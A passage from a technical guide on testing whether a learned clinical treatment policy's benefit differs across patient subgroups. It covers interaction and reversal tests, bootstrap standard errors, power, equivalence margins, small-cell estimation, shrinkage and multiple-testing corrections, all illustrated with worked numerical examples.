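The four groups contribute 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 3.6, so Q = 5.8. If all four true gains were equal, Q would follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of groups) and would average 3. A value of 5.8 or more would then occur 12% of the time. With only two groups, Q equals z², so the two tests give the same result.

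Godolphin and colleagues mention that researchers sometimes raise the significance threshold for interaction tests from 5% to 10% because the tests have little power, and that they should agree on this in advance. Testing many characteristics causes further problems, which a later section covers. Bornkamp and colleagues prefer not to use a strict threshold, and instead read the p-value as a measure of how well the data fit a model in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

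### Testing for a change of sign

In the table, the estimated gain is positive in three groups and negative in the oldest, but Q can't distinguish a real reversal from a difference in size alone. In 1985 Gail and Simon published a test for such reversals, which they call qualitative interactions. They consider a reversal usually more important for treatment than a difference in size.

The test divides each gain by its standard error and squares the result. The squares for the groups with positive gains add up to 6.25 + 7.11 + 1.78 = 15.1, and the one negative group contributes 0.64. The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, because a reversal is credible only if there is strong evidence on both sides. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual page of a statistics package, gives the p-value for k groups as

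p = Σ P(χ²ₕ > statistic) × B(h), summed over h = 1 to k − 1

where χ²ₕ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom and B(h) is the probability of h heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Here p = 0.42 × 3/8 + 0.73 × 3/8 + 0.89 × 1/8 = 0.54, so these data give no good reason to believe in a reversal.

The test requires strong evidence. With two groups, it is significant at 5% only if one gain is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other is at least 1.645 below. With four groups, only one of which loses, the loss must be at least 2.33 standard errors. The test needs only independent estimates and their standard errors, so it works for policy gains as well as drug effects. Held's R function, in *gailSimon*, takes only these inputs.

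A p-value of 0.54 does not show that the policy is safe for the oldest group, because the 95% interval for their gain runs from −6.9 to 2.9 points, which includes serious harm. To claim that every group benefits, an analyst needs evidence of a positive gain in each group separately. That evidence is missing even in the example of men and women, because the interval for women starts at −1.4.

### Standard errors when groups share a model

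The tests above use a standard error for each group's gain, which is easy to compute from importance sampling or cross-fitted doubly robust scores. An analyst subtracts each patient's observed reward from that patient's score, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of patients in the group. Taking the difference for each patient accounts for any correlation between the score and the reward. The standard deviation should be calculated separately for each group because scores vary more where overlap is poor.

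Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) has no such shortcut. One model fitted to all patients supplies the estimates for both men and women, so an error in the model affects both and the two estimates are no longer independent. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the existing one. For a difference between two groups it works like this:

1. Fit the FQE model to all patients and calculate d, the difference between the groups' gains.
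2. Draw the same number of patients at random with replacement, keeping each patient's whole trajectory together. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Refit the model to this new dataset and recalculate the difference, d*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the d* values is the standard error of d.

The algorithm in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) computes a 95% interval by finding the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the errors d* − d and subtracting each from d.

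Step 2 resamples patients rather than single decisions because successive decisions for one patient depend strongly on each other. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, compared the two methods in a toy navigation task where they could calculate the true distribution of errors. Resampling whole episodes, which correspond to patients here, reproduced that distribution closely, while resampling single steps gave an irregular and wrong one. They recommend resampling episodes when there are more than about 50, because with only 10 the intervals were too narrow. That figure comes from a simple task, and a small subgroup with poor overlap may need many more patients.

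Correlation between the groups' estimates changes the standard error of their difference. If the errors for men and women had a correlation of 0.5, that standard error would be √(1.5² + 2.0² − 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2.0) = 1.8 instead of 2.5. The smaller standard error can be misleading. If a shared model makes the groups' estimated gains too similar, it does so in every resample, and the bootstrap gives a small difference with a small standard error because it measures the noise in an estimate but not the model's bias.

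Hao and colleagues also keep the policy fixed while they resample. This is appropriate for a hospital that wants to know how one finished policy would affect its patients. But a different sample of patients would also have produced a different policy, perhaps with other recommendations for people over 80, because the sample included few of them. Analysts must account for this variation if they want to make a claim about the learning method, such as that it produces policies that help old and young equally. To do so, they have to retrain the policy on every resample and evaluate it on the patients left out, who make up about 37% of the total on average. If the true difference between groups had a standard deviation of 2 points across retrained policies, a standard error of 2.5 would grow to √(2.5² + 2²) = 3.2.

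### Why real differences are hard to detect

An interaction test needs far more patients than a test of the overall gain. Suppose that n patients divide into two equal halves and that their individual gains have the standard deviation σ. The overall gain then has a standard error of σ/√n. Each half has only n/2 patients, so its standard error is √2 × σ/√n. The difference between the halves has a standard error of

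√(2 + 2) × σ/√n = 2σ/√n

which is twice that of the overall gain. If the difference is as large as the overall gain, the study needs half the standard error to detect it with the same power, and halving a standard error takes four times as many patients. If the difference is half as large as the overall gain, the study needs a quarter of the standard error and sixteen times as many patients. In general the multiple is (2/r)², where r is the difference divided by the overall gain. For an overall gain of 3 points:

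| True gains in the two halves | Difference | Power if the study has 80% power for the overall gain | Patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 and 0.0 | 6.0 | 80% | Same number |
| 4.5 and 1.5 | 3.0 | 29% | 4 times |
| 3.75 and 2.25 | 1.5 | About 10% | 16 times |
| 3.3 and 2.7 | 0.6 | About 6% | 100 times |

Simulations by Brookes and colleagues agree with the second row, giving 29% power and a fourfold increase in sample size. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001), the fuller account of this work, reports that the sample must be at least 100 times as large when the difference between subgroups is less than 20% of the overall effect.

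Which row is realistic depends on the subject. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) suggests that a difference half the size of the overall effect is a reasonable default for a treatment that works fairly consistently, but calls this an assumption. Policy gains may vary more than drug effects, because if the policy doesn't change the care of one half of the patients, that half gains nothing, as in the first row.

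When power is low, the differences that reach significance also tend to be exaggerated. In the third row the true difference is only 0.7 standard errors, but an estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Gelman calculates that significant estimates average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true difference. If a true difference of 1.5 points reached significance, the published estimate would therefore average about 5 points.

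Large reversals are easier to detect, at least between groups of similar size. If two equal halves have gains of opposite sign and the overall gain is positive, the difference between them must be more than twice the overall gain, so the interaction test has more power than the test of the overall gain. This advantage disappears when the harmed group is small. Suppose 95% of patients gain 3 points and 5% lose 4. A study with 80% power for the overall gain would have only about 36% power to detect the 7-point difference. If a group makes up a share p of the patients, detecting a difference as large as the overall gain takes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as many patients as detecting the overall gain with the same power. This multiple is 4 for equal halves, 6.25 for a group of 20% and 11 for a group of 10%.

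These figures assume that every patient provides the same amount of information, which is rarely true in off-policy evaluation. In the earlier example of two groups of 500 patients with six decisions each, the limits on the standard errors were 10 and 4 percentage points of survival. The standard error of the difference could therefore be as large as √(10² + 4²) = 10.8 points. With a standard error that large, a difference of 20 points between the groups would not be significant.

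### Showing that the gains are similar

Because the test so often misses real differences, a non-significant result doesn't show that a policy works equally well in both groups. Ring, Day and Schall (2015) also explain in *Assessment of consistency of subgroup effects in clinical trials* that the test starts by assuming equal effects, and a test can reject its starting hypothesis but never confirm it. Researchers still draw this conclusion. *Efficacy, safety, and transcriptomic mechanisms of Fuzheng Yangxin formula for enhanced recovery*, a 2026 study of a herbal medicine after heart bypass surgery, describes effects as "highly consistent" across most subgroups because the interaction p-values exceeded 0.05, which could happen with almost any treatment if the study were small enough.

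Unlike a standard test, an equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the gains differ by an important amount, and rejecting this hypothesis requires precise data. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be clinically unimportant. The analyst then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and concludes that the gains are similar only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

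For men and women, the 90% interval is 1.5 ± 1.645 × 2.5, or about −2.6 to 5.6. With a margin of 2 points, the interval extends beyond the limits on both sides, so the data do not show consistency. The interaction test did not show a difference either. The right conclusion is that the study can't tell. Three other results are possible with the same margin:

| Difference (standard error) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 2 |
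|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (2.5) | −3.4 to 6.4 | −2.6 to 5.6 | Undecided |
| 0.3 (0.8) | −1.3 to 1.9 | −1.0 to 1.6 | Similar gains |
| 0.8 (0.3) | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 1.3 | A real difference, too small to matter |
| 5.0 (1.5) | 2.1 to 7.9 | 2.5 to 7.5 | An important difference |

The third row is typical of very large datasets. Grill, Ring and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing consistency in clinical trials with two subgroups and binary endpoints*, point out that, depending on the sample size, the interaction test can be too weak or so sensitive that it flags differences of no clinical relevance. They propose a test of the interval kind that compares each subgroup with the overall effect. They find that its power is lower when samples are smaller, margins are narrower or groups are unequal in size.

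Showing that subgroups benefit similarly requires a large sample. Even if the observed difference between men and women had been exactly zero, the study would have needed about four times as many patients for the 90% interval to fall within 2 points of zero. To have an 80% chance of meeting that standard when the true gains are identical, it would have needed about 13 times as many patients as it had.

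The margin is a clinical judgement. In its guidance for drug assessors, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) requires a decision, for each disease, on how large a difference would matter. The margin should also be small compared with the overall gain. Suppose the margin allows a difference of 2 points between two equally sized groups. If the average gain is 3.25 points, the worse-off group could still gain 2.25. If the average is 0.8, that group could lose 0.2 points and the two results would still count as similar. A composite reward like the one in the OVISS study makes the margin harder to set, because it is hard to say how many reward points matter to a patient.

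### Age and BMI without cut-points

Age and BMI are continuous, but most studies cut them into groups. The European Medicines Agency wants such groups to be meaningful for decisions in practice, and a familiar threshold such as a BMI of 30 is easy to apply. However, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* notes that cut-points may be unstable and that patients on either side of one may be very similar.

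Suppose ages are spread evenly from 40 to 90 and the true gain falls steadily from 7 points at 40 to −3 at 90. The policy then helps patients under 75 and harms those over 75. Moving the cut-point changes the result for "older patients" even though nothing about the policy has changed:

| Cut-point | Average gain, younger | Average gain, older |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
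| 65 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 75 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

An analyst who splits the sample at age 50 would report that both groups benefit, while one who splits it at 65 would report harm to the older group. Analysts can also try several cut-points and choose the one they like best. The research-methods blog Data Colada caricatures a researcher who lowers an interaction's p-value from 0.14 to 0.048 by splitting the sample at the median of the father's age.

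Cutting a continuous variable into groups also discards information. If age has a normal distribution and the gain changes with it in a straight line, a split at the median keeps only 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the trend, which is equivalent to throwing away more than a third of the patients. Using more groups helps, but a test that ignores their order still loses power. In the four age groups above, Cochran's Q gave p = 0.12. A straight line fitted to the same four gains, with the same weights, falls by 2.1 points per age group with a standard error of 0.94, which gives p = 0.02. The p-value is smaller because the line tests only for a steady rise or fall, whereas Q tests for any pattern of differences. The line's p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the line before seeing the data.

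Not every pattern is a line. If a policy helps patients of middling BMI and does little for the very thin and the very heavy, a straight line may be flat, and a split in the middle may show equal gains on both sides. A smooth curve can reveal such a pattern. One way to estimate it starts from the individual differences between doubly robust score and observed reward:

1. Regress these differences on BMI with a restricted cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at a few preset points, called knots, and continue as straight lines beyond the outermost ones. Four knots at fixed percentiles of BMI are usually enough.
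2. Test whether the curve is flat. With four knots it has three terms besides the constant, and the interaction test checks whether all three are zero.
3. Resample whole patients, as before, and refit the scores and the curve each time to get a confidence band.
4. Plot the curve and its band in points of survival, with a line at zero gain.

A simpler alternative is to average the differences in overlapping windows, such as the 300 patients nearest to each BMI value. With either method, the analyst can make comparisons that matter in practice, such as the gain at a BMI of 40 minus the gain at 25, and apply the equivalence margin to them.

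The curve is least reliable at its ends, where there are few patients and a handful of unusual scores can bend it. Beyond the last knot, the curve is a straight line, which may extend a trend into a range with almost no data. Plotting the effective sample size below the curve shows where the data are sparse, and the analyst should end the curve where hardly any patients received the treatments that the policy recommends.

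## What can be learned when a subgroup is small?

Dividing patients by age (four bands), sex, BMI (four classes) and comorbidity (none, moderate or high) creates 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 96 cells, so a cohort of 10,000 averages 104 patients per cell. If the effective sample size (ESS) is 2% of the number of patients, the average cell contains about as much information on the learned policy as two patients would. The last column of the table uses the limit on the standard error that Keramati and colleagues derived, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death.

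| Equal groups | Patients in each | ESS in each | Limit on the standard error (points of survival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 50 | 7 |
| 16 | 625 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 96 | 104 | 2 | 34 |

Real cells also differ in size. Suppose 10% of the patients are over 80, half are women, 3% are underweight and 20% have high comorbidity, and these characteristics are unrelated. The cohort would then include three underweight women over 80 with high comorbidity.

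An ESS of 2% is optimistic for some real datasets. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, only 25 of 3,855 test patients matched the learned policy, so at least 71 of 96 cells would have contained no match. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, fewer than two per cell on average. Rhee analysed 44,894 patients from a stroke registry, but the ESS was only 0.21% of that, or about 94 patients, which averages about one per cell.

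### How the estimates go wrong

Suppose three of the 104 patients in a cell received the recommended treatments throughout. Their weights are 16, 4 and 4, and the other 101 patients have weights of zero, so the ESS is 24²/288 = 2. If all three survived, weighted importance sampling estimates that 100% of patients in the cell would survive under the policy. If the patient with the largest weight had died, the estimate would be 33%.

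In small samples, weighted importance sampling is also biased towards the clinicians' policy. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) explain in *Bootstrapping with Models* that with a single patient it estimates the value of the clinicians' policy, because the weight cancels out (wR/w = R). As the number of patients grows, the estimate moves towards the value of the learned policy. They consider the related bias in a weighted doubly robust estimate harmless for deciding only whether the new policy is better than the old one, since a worse policy would still not look better. But in a subgroup check, this bias can make a harmful policy look neutral in the smallest subgroups.

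If the policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, the bias depends on which patients received the treatments it recommends. Gottesman and colleagues found that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform all the others they tested, because the only patients who matched it were low-risk patients whose doctors had seen no need for either treatment.

Some analysts soften such a policy so that fewer patients have a weight of zero. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual method, which gives the recommended treatment a probability of, say, 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the others. With 25 treatments, each of the others gets about 0.0004. If clinicians were equally likely to choose the recommended treatment or the one they gave, a single departure from the policy still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400.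 Softening therefore adds almost no information to a cell that already has some matching patients. It does produce an estimate for a cell with none, but that estimate depends mostly on the few patients who departed from the policy least.

Clipping, or capping large weights, stops one patient from dominating the estimate but adds bias. Suppose clinicians give the recommended treatment to 50% of patients in one half of a cell and 5% in the other, and survival with the treatment is 90% in the first half and 50% in the second. The policy's true value is then 70% survival. The correct weights are 2 and 20. Capping them at 10 raises the weighted estimate to 77% because it gives too little weight to the second half, where the policy would change care most.

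### Bootstrap intervals that are too narrow

In the cell with three matching patients, suppose again that all three survived. Every bootstrap resample that includes any of them then gives 100% survival, so the confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. (About 5% of resamples include none of them and give no estimate.) The bootstrap can't allow for deaths that the data don't contain. An exact calculation for three survivors out of three, ignoring the weights, gives a 95% interval of 29% to 100%.

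Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap confidence intervals "semi-safe" because they approximate the stated error rate without guaranteeing it. In two simulated control tasks, lower limits with a stated error rate of 5% generally met it, but could exceed it when there were only two trajectories. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics by the developers of a well-known sepsis policy, cites this line of work to argue that bootstrapping is safe enough for healthcare. That may be reasonable for a whole cohort with a large effective sample size (ESS), but a cell with an ESS of two is much closer to the two-trajectory case, where the error rate could exceed 5%.

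A biased estimate can also shift the whole interval away from the true value. In the simulations of *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026), how often bootstrap intervals contained the true value depended strongly on the error of the underlying estimate. Small samples can make intervals too narrow, but *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some versions of the bootstrap gave very wide intervals when there were few trajectories. Resampling from a fitted model gave shorter intervals with acceptable coverage, though in settings simple enough to list every state.

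### Bounds that hold for any sample size

Finite-sample bounds avoid the bootstrap's assumptions. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, states that with probability at least 1 − δ

true value ≥ estimate − b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of patients and b is the largest possible weighted reward, if rewards run from 0 to 1. With 104 patients who had all been treated under the learned policy, b would be 1 and the 95% lower bound would be 12 percentage points below the estimate. With two decisions and a ratio of up to 4 at each, b is 16 and the margin is 192 points, on a scale that has only 100. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 153,000 patients in that one cell.

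Longer sequences of decisions give far worse bounds. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) simulated 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 decisions each. The largest possible weighted reward was over a billion, although the largest observed was about 316. The estimated value was 0.191, but Hoeffding's lower bound was −5,831,000, even though the true value had to lie between 0 and 1. A bound that also uses the sample variance was −129,703.

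Capping each weighted reward at a threshold produced a useful lower bound of 0.154, but this required 100,000 trajectories. The bound remains valid because capping can only lower the average when rewards can't be negative. Applying the same method to deaths instead of survival gives a lower bound on mortality, which could reveal harm. Another method, *PERRY* (2025), adds synthetic trajectories and corrects them with importance sampling. Its intervals are valid even if the model that generates these trajectories is wrong, but this guarantee holds only as the real sample grows.

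Cautious bounds can also rule out every subgroup. Acharya and Yener (2026), in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, estimated how diabetes risk would change if people moved from obesity to a lower weight, among other hypothetical changes. One of their rules selected a subgroup for the change only if a finite-sample lower bound on its benefit was positive, and it sometimes selected none. A second rule, which shared information between subgroups, mostly led to the same selections as using no safety rule.

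### Shrinkage

Shrinkage combines a cell's own estimate with the overall gain:

shrunken gain = B × cell estimate + (1 − B) × overall gain

B = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the cell's estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true gains across groups. An estimate gets little weight if it is noisy or if the true gains hardly vary. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes this weighted average as a common approach to subgroups. It cites a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, where the method helped clarify whether the effect differed between Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world.

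Suppose the overall gain is 3 points and one cell has an estimate of −5 with a standard error of 6. The result depends on τ:

| τ | Share of groups assumed harmed | Weight on the cell's own data (B) | Shrunken gain (95% interval) | Probability of harm in this cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 10% | +2.2 (−1.5 to 5.9) | 12% |
| 4 | 23% | 31% | +0.5 (−6.0 to 7.1) | 44% |
| 6 | 31% | 50% | −1.0 (−9.3 to 7.3) | 59% |

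The second column assumes that the true gains follow a normal distribution around 3. It makes the choice of τ easier to judge, because a clinician may be more likely to have an opinion on whether the policy could harm a third of all groups than on a standard deviation. The shrunken gain becomes negative once τ exceeds about 4.6, and a study can report that tipping point alongside its preferred result.

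A handful of groups is too few to estimate τ precisely. For the four age groups in the earlier example, one standard method estimates it at 1.7, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 11. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends basing assumptions about τ on the overall effect that a trial was designed to detect. One option it discusses is a prior distribution (an assumption about τ that the data then update) whose scale equals that effect. For a planned gain of 3 points, this prior gives a 90% probability that two groups' true gains differ by 0.06 to 9.3 points, which leaves room for large differences.

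The formula also requires a reliable standard error. In the cell where all three matching patients survived, the bootstrap standard error is zero, so B is 1 and the least reliable estimate doesn't shrink at all. If the standard error is instead set to the limit of 34 points from the first table, with a τ of 2, B is 0.3%. The result is then almost entirely the overall gain and reflects almost nothing about the cell itself.

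### Can shrinkage hide a harmed minority?

Suppose the policy gains 3 points in 95 of the 96 cells and loses 5 in the last one, and every estimate has a standard error of 6. Without shrinkage, the harmed cell has an 80% chance of showing a negative gain, but so will about 29 of the 95 cells that benefit, and the analyst can't tell from the estimates which cell is really harmed. If the analyst shrinks every estimate towards 3 with a τ of 2, the average squared error falls from 36 to 0.9. However, no cell then shows a negative gain, not even the harmed one, whose estimate will be close to +2.2.

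The evidence that shrinkage improves average accuracy is good. In every scenario that Wolbers and colleagues simulated, shrinkage had a lower mean squared error than separate subgroup estimates. It was also more efficient at identifying a subgroup in which the treatment didn't work, so it doesn't always conceal exceptions. They recommend routinely showing shrunken estimates in trial reports. However, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) found some bias for subgroups whose effects truly differed. In *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020) studied the related problem of a small hospital dataset that borrows from a larger one. They show that simple borrowing is guaranteed to help only the subgroup that the larger dataset describes more accurately, so a group that is rare in both datasets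 may not benefit.

One technical response is to use a prior that shrinks small differences strongly but a few large ones only slightly, such as the regularised horseshoe that Wolbers and colleagues tested. This helps when a group clearly stands out. But in the example, the harmed cell is 8 points below the average with a standard error of 6, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors, so even this prior would probably shrink it strongly.

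The two sides are partly answering different questions. The shrunken estimate is usually a better guess of the gain in a cell than the raw one, but it is weak evidence that the policy is safe there, because with a B of 10%, nine-tenths of the weight comes from the overall result. A hospital that needs to know whether a policy harms a small group should look at the raw estimate and the probability of harm under several values of τ, and should not treat +2.2 as showing that the policy is safe.

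### Models that don't need 96 separate estimates

An additive model describes the gain in each cell as a sum:

gain = baseline + age term + sex term + BMI term + comorbidity term

An additive model requires 10 coefficients instead of 96 separate estimates. An analyst can fit it by regressing each patient's doubly robust score minus observed reward on indicators for the groups. Every patient over 80 contributes to the coefficient for that age band, whatever their sex, weight or other diseases.

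However, the model assumes that the terms add up. If a drug harms only people who are both very old and underweight, the model will estimate a smaller harm for all old patients and all underweight patients. Adding every pairwise combination of the characteristics would capture the harm specific to that group, but it takes another 29 coefficients, which also need shrinkage.

A hierarchical model can combine the two approaches by shrinking each cell towards its additive prediction instead of the overall gain. Suppose the overall gain is 3 and the terms for a cell are −3 for age, +0.5 for sex, −0.5 for obesity and −1 for comorbidity, so the additive prediction is −1. With a cell estimate of −5 and a B of 10%, the shrunken gain is −1.4, compared with +2.2 when shrinking towards the overall gain. The choice of target can therefore matter as much as the choice of τ.

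Wolbers and colleagues compared models that handle one characteristic at a time with global models that include all of them at once. The global models tended to have smaller errors and depended less on the prior, but they were slightly more biased and their intervals contained the true effect less often. The global models also assume that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect a larger difference by sex than by region. These results come from simulations of randomised trials and concern strata such as women or older patients, so they are only indirect evidence about cells in off-policy evaluation.

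### Reporting a cell that nobody can judge

If a study can't estimate the gain in a cell, it should report that as a result. Leaving the cell out, or giving it a p-value of 0.8, invites readers to assume that the policy works there as it does elsewhere. A conclusion of "no important difference" requires a successful equivalence test, while "not estimable" means that the records contain too little information for any conclusion. The two can appear side by side, as in this invented example:

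| Cell | Patients | Deaths | ESS | Gain in points (interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 50–64, BMI 25–30, no comorbidity | 520 | 94 | 210 | +6.0 (1.5 to 10.5) | Benefit |
| Women 65–79, BMI 25–30, moderate comorbidity | 310 | 62 | 95 | +1.0 (−6.3 to 8.3) | Undecided |
| Women 80+, BMI 30+, high comorbidity | 38 | 14 | 1.6 | None (−63 to 37) | Not estimable: too few matching patients |
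| Men 80+, BMI under 18.5, high comorbidity | 25 | 10 | 0 | None (−60 to 40) | Not estimable: clinicians never gave the recommended treatment |

The intervals in the last two rows cover every possible outcome for the recorded patients, from all of them dying under the policy to all of them surviving, and are not confidence intervals. The two rows have different reasons for this, which call for different remedies. More records from similar hospitals would help in the third row but not in the fourth, where somebody would first have to give such patients the treatment.

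An interval of this kind can be much narrower if the policy departs from recorded care in only a few patients. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examined this in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment built from intensive care records. Only 2,238 of its 17,825 combinations of state and treatment occurred more than 20 times, which was often enough for its developers to estimate what happens next. For the rest, the software assumes either an average result or death. A policy that treats at random has 78% survival under the first assumption and 1% under the second.

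Alif and colleagues propose reporting the whole range of possible values. Without further assumptions, the width of this range is the probability that a patient receives at least one of the rarely recorded treatments. For one learned policy this was 13.3%, so survival could lie anywhere between 70.5% and 83.8%. Of the comparisons between two policies that involved such treatments, only 6.6% could be settled from the records alone. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than the usual ones raised this share to 46.3%, but half of the additional conclusions would fail if even 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit were real. These figures are for whole populations, but an analyst could calculate a range for each cell in the same way.

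Analysts should set the minimum ESS for reporting an estimate before seeing the results, based on the precision the decision requires. Limiting the standard error to at most 5 points requires an ESS of about 100 when the group is much larger than 100 patients. A minimum set as a percentage of the group works less well because it allows larger standard errors in smaller groups. Rhee's threshold for the stroke registry was about 10% of the cohort. In a cell of 104 patients, the same percentage would be an ESS of 10, and the standard error could be as large as 15 points.

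### Merging categories and hiding small counts

Merging cells increases the information in each group, but often not by enough. Reducing age, BMI and comorbidity to two levels each leaves 16 cells, and at an ESS of 2% the limit on the standard error is still 14 points. Keramati and colleagues required at least 1,000 patients in every group they formed from sepsis records and still warned that the results were very sensitive to noise.

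Merging is an extreme form of shrinkage, because it assumes that the merged groups have the same gain. If a group of 40 patients loses 4 points and a neighbouring group of 360 gains 3, the merged group gains 2.3 on average, which hides the loss. Analysts should therefore merge only groups with similar physiology and current treatment, and decide on the merger before seeing any outcomes. A category such as "other", which combines groups only because they are small, has no clinical meaning, and its average may not apply to anyone in it.

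Privacy rules can keep small groups out of published results. The US agency that runs Medicare does not allow publications based on its patient data to show counts from 1 to 10, since a reader might recognise someone. Such a rule would hide the 10 deaths in the last row of the table above. It can also affect larger groups. If a table gives a total and all but one of its parts, a reader can find the missing number by subtraction, so the authors have to hide a second count.

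These rules protect patients, but they remove the groups about which least is known, and readers can't tell whether the authors checked a missing cell and hid it or never examined it. Authors can keep the row, replace the count with "10 or fewer", and explain why the gain can't be estimated. They can also publish the result for the nearest merged group large enough to show, and name the cells it contains.

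## What changes when many subgroups are tested or searched?

Suppose a policy gives every patient the same gain, and an analyst runs 12 independent interaction tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference, so the chance that all 12 do is 0.95¹², or 54%. This leaves a 46% chance that at least one characteristic seems to change the benefit when none does. With 17 characteristics, the median number in the treatment-effect models that Selby and colleagues reviewed, this false-positive chance would be 58%.

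Estimates with the wrong sign are also common. Suppose ten equally large groups all truly gain 3 points, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 3 points. Each estimate has a 16% chance of falling below zero, so the chance that at least one group looks harmed is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%. The overall estimate has an expected z of √10, or 3.2, so most such studies would show a clear average benefit and apparent harm in at least one group. On average, the worst of the ten estimates would be −1.6 points and the best +7.6.

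In the same example, the chance that any group's estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors below zero is only 1.5%. A significant loss like this therefore deserves attention, but a negative estimate alone in one of ten groups is very weak evidence of harm.

### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known illustration comes from ISIS-2, a trial that gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from a collaboration of cancer trial researchers, lists the deaths in the first five weeks:

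| Star sign | Deaths, aspirin | Deaths, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but it seemed to do nothing for people born under Libra or Gemini. SHEU's *Astrology aspirin and your heart* reports that the journal's editors or reviewers had asked for results by subgroup. The statistician Richard Peto opposed such data dredging in principle, and he and his colleagues agreed only after adding an analysis by star sign.

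An interaction test would not have exposed the error. A rough test on these figures, comparing Libra and Gemini with the other ten signs, gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is valid only if the two signs were chosen before anyone saw the data on deaths. Twelve signs form 66 possible pairs, and multiplying the p-value by 66 to correct for choosing among them raises it to about 1, the maximum.

### Correcting for the number of tests

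The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Equivalently, an analyst with 12 tests can lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are related. But it reduces power, so a difference that a single test at the 0.05 threshold would detect 80% of the time would pass the stricter threshold only 47% of the time.

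Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. With 12 tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Control of the false discovery rate has a more modest aim. It allows some false alarms but limits their average share among the differences an analyst reports. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst compares the k-th smallest of 12 p-values with 0.05 × k/12, finds the largest k that passes, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. This is valid if the tests are independent or positively correlated. Here are invented results for 12 tests, of which the other seven have p-values above 0.05:

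| Characteristic | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 0.0030 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| Age | 0.0044 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| BMI | 0.0110 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| Diabetes | 0.0150 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| Sex | 0.0400 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |

Without correction, the analyst would report five differences. Bonferroni keeps only kidney disease, Holm keeps kidney disease and age, and false discovery control keeps everything except sex. Holm suits researchers who want to state firmly that the benefit depends on a characteristic. False discovery control suits a list of leads for later studies, where one wrong lead among many does little damage.

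Acharya and Yener applied Holm's procedure to a related problem, comparing several ways of forming subgroups in three experiments on diabetes risk and sleep. A different clustering method had the best estimate in each experiment, but no difference between methods was significant after the correction. Even the uncorrected confidence intervals all included zero, so the changes in which method ranked first may be only noise.

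### Strata that share patients

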